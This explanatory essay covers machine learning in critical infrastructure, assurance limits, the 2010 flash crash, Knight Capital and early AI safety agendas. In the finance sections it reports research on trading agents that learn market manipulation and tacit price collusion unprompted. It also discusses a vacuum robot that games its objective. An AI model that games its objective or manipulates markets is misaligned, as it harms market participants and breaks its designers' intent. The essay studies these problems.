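# Machine learning in critical infrastructure and the origins of AI safety research

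## What critical infrastructure is and why learned components are hard to assure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society's safety, health or economy, such as power, water, finance, transport and hospitals. Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting its behaviour to data instead of having a programmer write out the rules. Infrastructure now uses such software in many places, to predict electricity demand, sort hospital patients by risk, steer cars and, in some plants, set the controls. The first research agendas in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, appeared between 2015 and 2017 and took some of their examples from such settings. It is still disputed whether infrastructure drove that research or mainly provided examples for it.

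The US legal definition of critical infrastructure dates from shortly after the attacks of September 2001. The definition, which is still law, covers physical or virtual systems and assets whose loss would debilitate national security, the national economy, or public health or safety (Congressional Research Service, *Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates federal work in this area, lists 16 sectors in *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defence industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation; and water and wastewater.

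The European Union instead defines critical infrastructure by the service it supports. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, it is any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an essential service. A service is essential if it is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. The directive lists 11 sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure (which includes cloud and data-centre providers), public administration, space, and food. Operators that a member state identifies as critical entities take on legal duties.

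The American wording encourages people to list assets, and the early lists were poor. The Department of Homeland Security's national database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy has since moved part of the way towards protecting functions. Under this approach, water should keep flowing when a given pump fails, so that no single pump is critical. The functional view is more useful for software. If a grid operator schedules power stations using the output of a small forecasting model, the electricity supply depends on that model, even though few people would list it as a vital national asset.

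In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the US government to designate key AI models, AI companies and their supporting industries as critical infrastructure (Johnson, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, 2026). The group argued that many sectors now rely on a handful of models, so one attack could spread across several sectors at once.

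### Operational technology and the control loop

Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, such as the one that regulates the water level in a town's water tower. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes control loops in a 2023 guide to securing operational technology.

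A sensor in a water tower measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller needs an estimate of the system's state, which here is little more than the reading itself. On a power grid, it isn't possible to put a meter at every point, so software has to infer the missing flows from the existing meters. The controller compares the estimate with a target, called the set point, and uses an algorithm to compute a command. An actuator, such as a pump or a valve, carries out the command. The sensor then measures the new water level and the loop repeats. Cycle times for such loops range from milliseconds to minutes. A human operator monitors the system on a screen, changes set points and takes over when something looks wrong.

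Engineers can also configure the same equipment to run in an open loop, where the pump follows fixed settings regardless of the level, or in manual mode, where people control everything. Some monitoring systems have no connection between sensor and actuator, so a person reads the values and decides what to do. A stock exchange or a hospital ward is not operational technology in the strict sense, but both follow the same sequence, in which data come in, a person or a machine judges the situation, and an order or a treatment goes out.

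Failures can spread from one loop to the next. In an example from NIST, a microwave link carrying control data for a power network breaks down. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The imbalance then spreads through the grid, causing a blackout that could affect refineries, pipelines and water treatment works.

### Four levels of authority

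A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. It can sit almost anywhere in the control loop, and may turn a camera image into a reading, estimate the system's state, or choose the command. Safety depends less on the component's position than on its authority, which is how much it may do by itself. There are four levels of authority.

- Forecast: the component predicts a quantity, and people or other software decide what to do about it. A model predicts tomorrow evening's electricity demand.
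- Rank: the component puts cases in order, and so settles what people look at first. A model sorts a city's water mains by their likelihood of bursting.
- Advise: the component recommends a particular action, which a person accepts or rejects. A model suggests to a dispatcher which train to hold at a junction.
- Act: the component's output goes to the actuator without anyone's approval. A model sets the speed of the pumps.

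The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) instead sorts uses in infrastructure into descriptive, predictive, prescriptive and proactive. Rerouting traffic is "prescriptive" in that scheme. But a system that proposes a new route to a traffic controller and one that changes the signals itself pose very different safety problems, even though they differ only in their level of authority.

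In practice the levels overlap. A forecast that feeds an automatic scheduler has much the same effect as an action, and so does advice that the operator lacks the time or information to question. NIST points out that people may be unable to meet the timing demands of some processes, which is a reason for automating them. The National Academies cite studies in which human monitoring of robots broke down as the tasks grew more complex and the number of robots increased. A human approver is therefore a safeguard only to the extent that the person could have noticed the error and stopped it.

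### How a component learns, and how it goes wrong

During training, an algorithm adjusts a component's internal numbers, of which there may be millions, until the component's outputs match a set of examples as closely as possible. A power company might train a demand forecaster on ten years of hourly consumption and weather records.

A learning system is built to maximise or minimise a quantity called the objective function, which defines what doing a task "as well as possible" means. The function contains only what its designers put into it. If the objective function for a set of water pumps includes only the electricity bill, training can produce a controller that lets the water pressure drop on the upper floors of the town's buildings.

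In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives scores for their results and shifts towards the actions that scored well. A controller for a building's cooling, for example, might try different fan speeds and score higher for using less power. This trial and error is harmless in a simulator but can cause damage in a live plant. One of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is safe exploration, which means learning by trying actions without causing serious harm.

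Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It occurs, for example, when a demand-forecasting model trained on a decade of mild winters is used during a record freeze. Smaller shifts can also reduce performance. The National Academies report that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners are less accurate on images from other machines, and that systems for diagnosing pneumonia do poorly on data from other hospitals. They also describe a racing drone, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers altered the track slightly, the human champions won easily.

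A silent failure is a wrong output that carries no sign of being wrong, so no person or safeguard reacts. The drone's failure on the altered track was not silent, because the pilots could see it losing. A broken level gauge is often noticed too, because it reads zero or nothing and sets off an alarm. But a forecast of electricity demand that is a tenth too low looks like any other forecast, so nobody starts the reserve power station.

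### How engineers make dangerous equipment safe

Safety engineering is much older than machine learning. It usually begins with a hazard analysis, in which a team lists what could go wrong (the tank overflows, the boiler exceeds its rated pressure), works out which faults could cause each hazard, and judges how likely and how bad each outcome would be. The team then derives written requirements from the hazards, such as closing the inlet valve within two seconds once the water passes a certain mark. Programmers write code for each requirement, and a reviewer can trace each hazard through the requirements to the code, or trace the code back to the hazard.

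Verification means proving that a system meets a stated formal requirement. Validity is the separate question of whether a system that meets its requirements also behaves as people want. Even a perfectly verified valve controller is no help if the team set the wrong threshold in its requirements.

Because parts break anyway, engineers add protections around them, such as hard limits and fallbacks. A hard limit is a fixed rule outside the component that blocks or corrects its actions. A fallback is a simpler controller or human procedure that takes over when the component stops. NIST recommends that critical components have a redundant counterpart and that plants be able to step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more human involvement, and then to manual operation.

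This method is hard to apply to learned components for several reasons, starting with the requirements. No document specifies line by line what a trained network should do, and none of the network's millions of parameters corresponds to a requirement that a reviewer could check. Often nobody could have written such a document. Engineers use learning to recognise pedestrians, for example, because no one has managed to describe a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

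Developers use measured performance as a substitute for a specification. They hold back part of the data, test the trained model on it and report, say, 99% accuracy. Using that figure to predict future accuracy assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the test cases. If the data come mostly from ordinary days, the figure reveals little about the unusual conditions that hazard analysis mostly covers.

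### Copies that fail together

Redundancy depends on an assumption of its own, and its arithmetic shows how much. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a case in which three separately written programs control a machine. Each gives a wrong output once in a million executions (p = 10⁻⁶), and the system fails only if at least two are wrong on the same input. If the programs fail independently, the probability of that is

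3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

per execution. At one execution a second this comes to about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in some 93 million hours. Three mediocre programs have made one excellent system. Without independence the same three programs are compatible with a failure probability anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred for each hour.

If three copies of one trained network replace the three programs, and all read the same sensor, they err on the same inputs. Voting never catches these errors, so the system fails as often as a single copy would, at 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour, or about once in 280 hours. The copies still protect against a burnt-out processor, but not against a gap in the training data. If the same model runs in a thousand substations, they all share that gap.

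Using different programs helps less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program, written by separate programmers, on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the experimenters could reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Networks of different designs that learned from the same records have even more in common, so it would be surprising if they did better, though the experiment is not direct evidence about networks.

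Testers also cannot easily discover that failures coincide. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate is once in ten million hours, a thousand times worse, a century of testing will most likely reveal no joint failure.

### Why testing alone cannot settle it

When nobody can read a learned component's logic or estimate its failure rate by multiplying small probabilities together, engineers could run it for a long time and count the failures, but this does not work for the most demanding uses.

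Suppose a component fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a component with rate λ would survive it only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3/λ.

By the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years. Ten thousand units running in parallel would need 34 years without a failure in any of them.

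Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, write that engineers usually require life-critical systems to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ over missions of one to ten hours. Testing a program and fixing faults as they appear is too slow a way to reach such a target. Extrapolating from one program's repair history, they estimated that the last fault that had to be fixed to meet it would take some 340,000 years to appear.

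All this applies to ordinary software as much as to learned components, and it has exceptions. For a target of one failure in 10,000 hours, the rule of three requires 30,000 hours of testing, which a hundred units can complete in under two weeks. Systems that make decisions infrequently are also easier to test. If a program makes one decision a day and each decision can be tested in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula requires only about 1.3 years of testing, even for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. A forecasting program that runs once a day might be testable in this way.

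Machine learning makes the problem worse. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate and test conditions that match real ones, and distribution shift violates both assumptions. Retraining produces a new component, so the hours accumulated by the old one do not strictly apply. With conventional software, engineers can also reason from the code to the requirement, but a large network gives them much less to reason from.

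So engineers often try to assure a hard limit around the learned component instead of the component itself. If a simple rule keeps a pump within its rated speed whatever the network commands, engineers only need to prove that the rule works. The National Academies note that researchers have used formal control theory to build such guardrails for learned controllers, but that most robotics problems are too complex for these techniques. Somebody must also know in advance which outputs are dangerous. A limit can easily block a pump speed above the rating, but it would miss a demand forecast that is wrong by a tenth, because that forecast is well inside any range a sensible engineer would permit.

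## Finance: the flash crash of May 2010 and the fear of interacting trading programs

Trading programs have the highest of the four levels of authority. They place and cancel orders on exchanges without anyone's approval, and they react far faster than a person can. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, many such programs reacted to one another and contributed to a steep fall and recovery in US markets that took little more than half an hour. The selling program that regulators put at the centre of the crash followed a fixed rule that people had written and did not use machine learning. Within a few years, AI safety researchers were nonetheless discussing the crash as a possible preview of what happens when automated systems interact at high speed.

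### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the standard account. Prices were already swinging that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Selling E-minis helps protect shareholders against losses, because the seller gains when the market falls.

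The company left the selling to an execution program, which feeds a large order into the market in small pieces. The program was set to target 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute. Its rule ignored price and time, so a falling price alone would not slow the selling.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long, were among the first buyers. Arbitrageurs also bought the cheap E-minis and at the same moment sold matching funds or shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. Few buyers held their contracts for long, and the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. *Securities trading*, in the finance magazine Euromoney, calls this a "hot-potato" effect. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders in the E-mini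 market totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the figure at the start of the day.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by the economists Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues published in final form in 2017, explains how the safeguard works. Many traders leave standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each such sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. The safeguard is triggered when such a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts. The safeguard is a hard limit on the whole market and works without anyone knowing which program is at fault.

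Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started. The pause did not cover individual shares, though, and some kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many of these orders came from retail customers.

### How trading volume fed back into the selling rate

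The program could not distinguish repeated trading of the same contracts from real demand, so its 9% target was less cautious than it sounds. The target kept the seller to no more than about a tenth of the market, but volume measures how often contracts change hands, and a contract that ten traders pass along in a minute counts ten times.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that other people's trading comes to B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the first sale. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, so the volume in minute t is

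V(t) = B + 0.09 × m × V(t − 1).

If 0.09 × m is less than 1, volume settles at B / (1 − 0.09m). On the three days before the crash, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market traded 98.67 contracts a second on average, or about 6,000 a minute. With B = 6,000 the model gives these results:

| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Volume settles at (contracts a minute) | Program sells (contracts a minute) |
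|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,593 | 593 |
| 5 | 10,909 | 982 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 5,400 |
| 12 | no limit | no limit |

The tipping point is at m ≈ 11.1, but the selling rate can climb quickly even below it. With m = 10, the program sells 540 contracts in the first minute, 1,026 in the second and about 2,530 in the sixth, although its settings have not changed and no new buyer has arrived.

The real figures show the same pattern. At the normal pace of trading, a 9% share of trading would have meant about 530 contracts a minute, and the whole order would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes. The program sold about 2,600 a minute up to the pause, roughly five times as many. Feedback does not explain all of that difference, because the market was nervous and other people were trading heavily for their own reasons. A cap on the number of contracts sold per minute, or a rule to stop below a certain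 price, would have broken the loop in either case.

### Did the fast traders cause the fall?

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day while holding only small positions, and labelled the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They classified the accounts using the three days before the crash, so behaviour during the crash could not affect the grouping.

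The High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and both groups together never held more than 6,000, while the sell order was for 75,000. In the minutes before the low point, investors selling to reduce their positions outweighed those buying to build them by about 30,000 contracts. The fast traders would not have absorbed an imbalance that large. Other traders took most of it, many of them probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

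The economists then tested whether the High Frequency Traders had behaved differently as prices fell. They compared changes in holdings with changes in price second by second and found no significant break from the pattern of the previous days, although the slower Market Makers did change their pattern. Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders also aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts while prices dropped further.

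Fast traders' ordinary behavior may have been enough to do harm. They tend to take the last orders at a price just before it moves, which economists call sniping stale quotes. On the three normal days, they accounted for 34% of aggressive selling overall, but 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before the price ticked down. This costs slower traders a little on a quiet day, but it could speed up a fall when hardly any buyers are left.

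Successive versions of the paper state the conclusion differently. In 2011 Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. In 2014 they wrote that the traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The 2017 version reports only the narrower finding that the traders' pattern did not change. These statements are compatible, since unchanged behaviour can do more damage in changed conditions, but the data support the last most directly. The regulators' report relied in part on an early version of the same analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

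Several market participants told Euromoney that the big sell order did not start the crash. The seller, which the press named as Waddell & Reed, replied in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. The day's total is a poor basis for judging the order's size, because the program was set to make up 9% of the market while it ran, and the order was more than twelve times what the intermediaries were willing to hold between them. The order was large enough to matter, but it is harder to show that the crash would not have happened without it.

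### Knight Capital: a failure of a different kind

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. One of its programs plainly did not work as intended, whereas most programs in the flash crash did, although people often mention the two events together. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the mistake.

Knight used a program called a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the function that counted how many shares the router had already bought or sold, and did not retest the old code. As a result, the old code could no longer detect when an order was complete. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had turned the old code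 on and off. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated the old code, which generated about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed $3.15 billion of others. The error also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

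Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the old code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Then, while trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run the old code as well. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, and instead let engineers diagnose the problem while the router continued to trade.

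A hard limit could have contained the loss. Six months after the flash crash, the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to block orders that exceed preset capital limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any system that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty, and the loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

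None of this involved learning, but a firm can forget a server just as easily when the new version is a trained model.

### Why safety researchers took up finance

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, brought these concerns into AI safety research. In 2015 he won a $200,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. His proposal, which appears in the institute's *Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System*, began with the crisis of 2008. He argued that a financial crisis is an information event, made up of shocks to beliefs about what assets are worth and who can pay their debts, yet it destroys real output and jobs. Programs already dominated trading in many assets, and nobody understood well how this affected stability.

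Wellman planned to build simulated markets, fill them with trading programs and look for weaknesses. The results of such a simulation depend heavily on how the researcher decides the traders behave, so he planned to let the programs choose among many strategies and to study the combinations in which none of them could gain by switching. He also wanted to trace how a sudden price movement could spread through networks of debt to the wider financial system.

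Wellman presented *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* in June 2016 at a colloquium on robust and beneficial AI. He named three differences between trading algorithms and human traders.

- Speed and precision: they respond faster than people can, and coordinate actions across many markets. In one of his examples a New York trader splits an order between exchanges. Fast traders see the first part arrive in Weehawken, New Jersey, and race the rest to two other exchanges, with about 200 microseconds to spare.
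- Autonomy: they apply programmed or learned models to circumstances that their designers may not have foreseen.
- Scalability: a firm can copy a method to other securities and exchanges all over the world.

Only autonomy has much to do with learning. The selling program of 2010 and Knight's router were both fast, and the router ran on several servers, but both followed instructions rather than learning. Wellman's proposal for dealing with speed also works for any program, learned or not. An exchange could collect orders and match them once a second instead of continuously, so that arriving a few microseconds early would bring no advantage.

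To describe how far a profit-seeking program might go, Wellman imagined an arbitrage bot, a program that looks for the same asset at different prices. If a share costs $30 on one market and $32 on another, the bot buys on the first, sells on the second and keeps $2. He then set out four levels of increasingly aggressive behaviour:

1. The bot passively searches for price differences that already exist.
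2. It enlarges them by deliberately moving the market.
3. It creates new ones, for instance by inventing financial instruments or splitting up a market.
4. It maliciously subverts markets.

A common method at the second level is spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept. Wellman showed a real case from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in which a trader named Coscia first offered to buy 17 lots at 115.86. Coscia then placed orders to sell 261 lots within a quarter of a second, giving the impression that the price was about to drop. Somebody sold Coscia the 17 lots, and Coscia cancelled the large sell orders. Coscia then did the reverse, placing large buy orders in order to sell the 17 lots at 115.88. The sequence lasted 609 milliseconds.

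A person chose to use spoofing in this case, but the concern for AI safety is that a program might discover it alone. If a bot's objective function contains only profit, spoofing scores well and nothing counts against it. In an interview for *The Financial World of AI* (Davey, 2017), Wellman said the Michigan group had reproduced spoofing in laboratory models to learn how to detect it and how to design markets that resist it. Later work by Wellman's student Megan Shearer showed how a trading algorithm could learn to manipulate a market without being instructed to. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Senate testimony*, Wellman told a US Senate committee about Shearer's work in 2023 and pointed out that much of the law on manipulation depends on intent, which leaves it unclear whose intent counts when a program has taught itself to manipulate.

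The evidence is thinner for the upper levels. Davey's examples include fake items on a market and hacked accounts that report false events, which the article presents as things future agents may learn. The article also gets Knight's failure slightly wrong. It says new software set off a testing program, but the SEC found that the program was disused code from Knight's live system.

In the same interview, Wellman said he hoped that regulating present-day trading agents would provide lessons for the time "when the superintelligence comes along". Finance was therefore worth studying both for its own sake and as practice for dealing with more advanced AI.

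### The dispute over 18,520 ultrafast events

If fast programs destabilise one another, one might expect many small crashes as well as an occasional big one. Wellman's talk cited a 2013 paper, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, in which Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 "ultrafast extreme events" in five years, or about 15 every trading day. They argued that such sudden jumps must come from the interaction of trading programs.

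Wellman also presented a competing explanation from Golub, Keane and Poon's *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). They examined mini flash crashes in US shares during the four most volatile months between 2006 and 2011, and blamed market rules and the spread of trading across many exchanges. US rules generally send an order to the exchange with the best price, but protect only the best price on each exchange, not the offers queued behind it. An intermarket sweep order lets the sender bypass the usual routing.

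Suppose two exchanges each have a buyer for 100 shares at $10.00. The next bid on the first exchange is $9.60 or lower, while the second has buyers for 5,000 shares at $9.99. A seller in a hurry sends a sweep order for 100 shares to the second exchange, which satisfies the rule, and one for 1,000 shares to the first. After 100 shares sell on the first exchange, the price there drops to $9.60 or lower, even though buyers on the second would have paid $9.99, so a single seller has caused what looks like a tiny crash.

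The two explanations call for different remedies. If Golub and colleagues are right, regulators could prevent many of these events by changing one order type and one rule, without knowing anything about the programs. Johnson and colleagues' explanation is more worrying for AI safety, because it would mean that even well-behaved programs could be dangerous in combination. Counting the events cannot settle which explanation is right, because the speed of a price jump does not show how many programs took part. Some of the 18,520 events may well have had one cause and some the other.

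### Traders that learn

Experiments with reinforcement learning give better evidence about learned components, though most concern shops or manufacturers that set prices, not traders. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), agents trained with two standard deep reinforcement learning methods learned to charge more than the competitive price in a simulated market. Nobody had told them to, and each agent's reward was its own profit.

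The economics of repeated competition explain why this can happen. Take two sellers who each earn 10 per round if both keep prices high and 4 if both compete. A seller who undercuts the other earns 18 once, and then 4 in every later round because the rival retaliates. If a profit in the next round is worth δ times a profit now, keeping the price high pays when

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ / (1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 8/14 ≈ 0.57.

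Designers of learning agents usually set the discount factor δ at 0.9 or more so that the agents give substantial weight to later rewards. If an agent cuts its price and then earns less for many rounds because its rivals retaliate, it can therefore learn not to cut prices, without any communication or agreement between the agents.

High prices alone do not prove that pricing agents have learned to collude, since badly trained agents may have failed to find the competitive price. Researchers therefore force one agent to cut its price and watch how the others respond. If the others punish the cut and prices later climb back, the agents have learned something that works like a cartel. A later revision of *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes experiments that showed both the punishment and the recovery. It also reports 2026 work by Frick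 in which newer methods reached high prices after much less training than older ones. That weakens the objection that collusion takes too long to learn to matter in practice.

The main result for financial markets comes from a 2025 paper by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* summarises it as finding that traders using reinforcement learning can sustain collusive profits, and that this affects how efficient prices are. Prices are informative because traders act on what they know. If informed traders hold back to protect their joint profits, prices reflect less of what they know. Everyone who relies on those prices, including companies raising money, then has worse information, and there is no crash to reveal the problem.

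All this took place in simulations, and how often it happens on real exchanges is an open question. Trading firms keep their methods secret. Wellman told the Senate in 2023 that nobody could tell from public information how much AI was used in algorithmic trading, or what kind.

### Calmer markets and faster crises

Automation has benefited investors, and even the SEC's order against Knight lists faster execution and some lower costs. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, expect AI to smooth out everyday fluctuations in the financial system but make rare crises more intense.

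The argument starts from the premise that a bank maximises profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and tries to survive on the remaining day. When a shock arrives, the bank must either run, by selling risky assets and calling in loans, or stay, by holding on or even buying. Running is a costly mistake if no crisis follows, but staying can destroy the bank if one does.

A small change in estimated risk can switch a system from buying to selling. Suppose running without need costs 1, staying through a crisis costs 20, and the probability of a crisis is p. Running has the lower expected cost when 20p > 1 − p, which means p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. A system that estimates the risk at 4% therefore buys, which calms the market, but at 5% it sells. Its selling raises the risk for every other bank, which gives their systems a reason to sell too, and the first to sell gets the best price. According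 to Danielsson and Uthemann, a crisis that once took days or weeks to unfold could then take minutes or hours.

The estimate of p is likely to be poor when it matters most. A typical developed country has a systemic banking crisis in one year out of 43, so there are few examples to train on, and each crisis differs from the last. Banks also do not reveal in advance how they will react under stress, and may not know. This distribution shift is especially hard to handle because the other systems in the market cause part of it. Banks are also more likely to make the same mistake at the same time if a few suppliers provide the models for many of them.

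Danielsson and Uthemann think that AI amplifies the old fundamental causes of crises rather than adding a new one. These causes are heavy borrowing, the rush for safe assets under stress, and mistrust among firms that cannot see each other's positions. They acknowledged in 2024 that AI had not yet caused a notable crisis, and reasoned from earlier trading algorithms, including those they hold responsible for the record one-day stock market fall of 19 October 1987. The forecast of faster crises therefore rests on theory and analogy. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how large the effect would be.

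Danielsson and Uthemann also found that the authorities were slow to respond. The International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the European Central Bank had all published on AI by then, but most work by central banks and regulators dealt with the conduct and soundness of individual firms, and much less with system-wide crises. Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks build their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of private firms. A central bank could then present a hypothetical shock to all the firms' systems, add up their responses, feed the total back to them and repeat, to see whether the selling dies out or grows. They concede that once firms know how the central bank's system judges them, they can learn to game it.

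## The research agendas of 2015 to 2017 and the place of infrastructure in them

Calls for safe autonomous software predate the grant programme that paid for Wellman's work on markets. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni warned that society would reject autonomous agents (programs that act on their own) without "some credible means of making them safe". In 2001 Paulo Lisboa reported to Britain's workplace safety regulator on neural networks in safety-related industry. Between 2015 and 2017 AI researchers published several lists of safety problems and raised money to work on them. All the lists mention systems such as cars, markets or power grids, though often in only a sentence or two.

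### Four kinds of robustness

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) quotes Weld and Etzioni's warning and proposes research that might address it. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute. They drafted the article with help from people at a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and AI Magazine first published it that year. An open letter based on the article collected more than 8,000 signatures.

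The article sorts the ways an AI system can fail into four areas of research:

- Verification: proof that the system does what its specification demands ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity: whether a system that passes this test also behaves as people want ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security: how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control: how people can keep meaningful control of a system once it is running.

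A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For a water tower, φ might be that water never flows in faster than a certain rate, and ψ that the tank never overflows. Even if the theorem is true, the tower can serve the town badly. Someone may install a larger supply pipe, which makes φ false, and the tank overflows. Or φ may hold while the controller satisfies ψ by keeping the tank empty. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it keeps dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. No proof can rule out such a bad requirement, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check the requirement against.

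Learning makes verification harder too. Learning theory offers some guarantees, but they mostly cover unrealistically simple settings, and even there they need prohibitively many examples. A textbook bound gives an idea of how many. Suppose a learner chooses one of N possible models, and the chosen model makes no mistakes on m training examples. Its error rate is then below ε with confidence 1 − δ if

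m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can take N = 2^32,000,000 different forms, so ln N is about 22 million. Guaranteeing an error rate below one in a thousand would take about 22 billion examples, all from the same source as the future cases. Real networks often perform well after training on far fewer examples, but without that guarantee.

Russell and colleagues cite self-driving vehicles, trading systems and autonomous weapons as reasons for this research, since their development had increased interest in systems with strong guarantees. They mention self-driving cars again under verification, validity and control, and call automated vehicles a test-bed for ways of passing control between a machine and a person. Their discussion of the four areas does not return to trading or cover power grids or hospitals. The second half of the article covers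 long-term research on systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

### What the first grants paid for

The open letter also attracted a $10 million pledge from Elon Musk. In mid-2015, the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced 37 winning teams from nearly 300 applicants and put the total awarded at about $7 million. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.

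The institute published summaries of all 37 projects. Leaving out weapons, eleven projects have a summary or abstract that names a critical system in transport, finance, health care or power. This count is generous because it includes projects that name such a system only as a passing example. Eight of the eleven mention cars, and only one mentions electricity grids. That project, by Benjamin Rubinstein, concerned attacks on learning systems, and its abstract lists smart utility grids alongside advertising, credit risk and other uses.

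Counting only projects that clearly study such a system leaves two, Wellman's on finance and André Platzer's on proving the safety of AI in physical systems such as cars and aircraft. By comparison, 13 summaries mention machines with general intelligence equal to or greater than a person's. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to study policy for such machines.

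These counts are weak evidence about AI research as a whole, because the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals gave priority to research that would keep AI safe even if its abilities came to far exceed current ones. Work on near-term problems qualified if it was likely to be an important first step toward that goal. The institute also wanted research that public agencies and companies would not ordinarily fund, so an engineer who wanted to certify a neural network for a power station had good reason to apply elsewhere.

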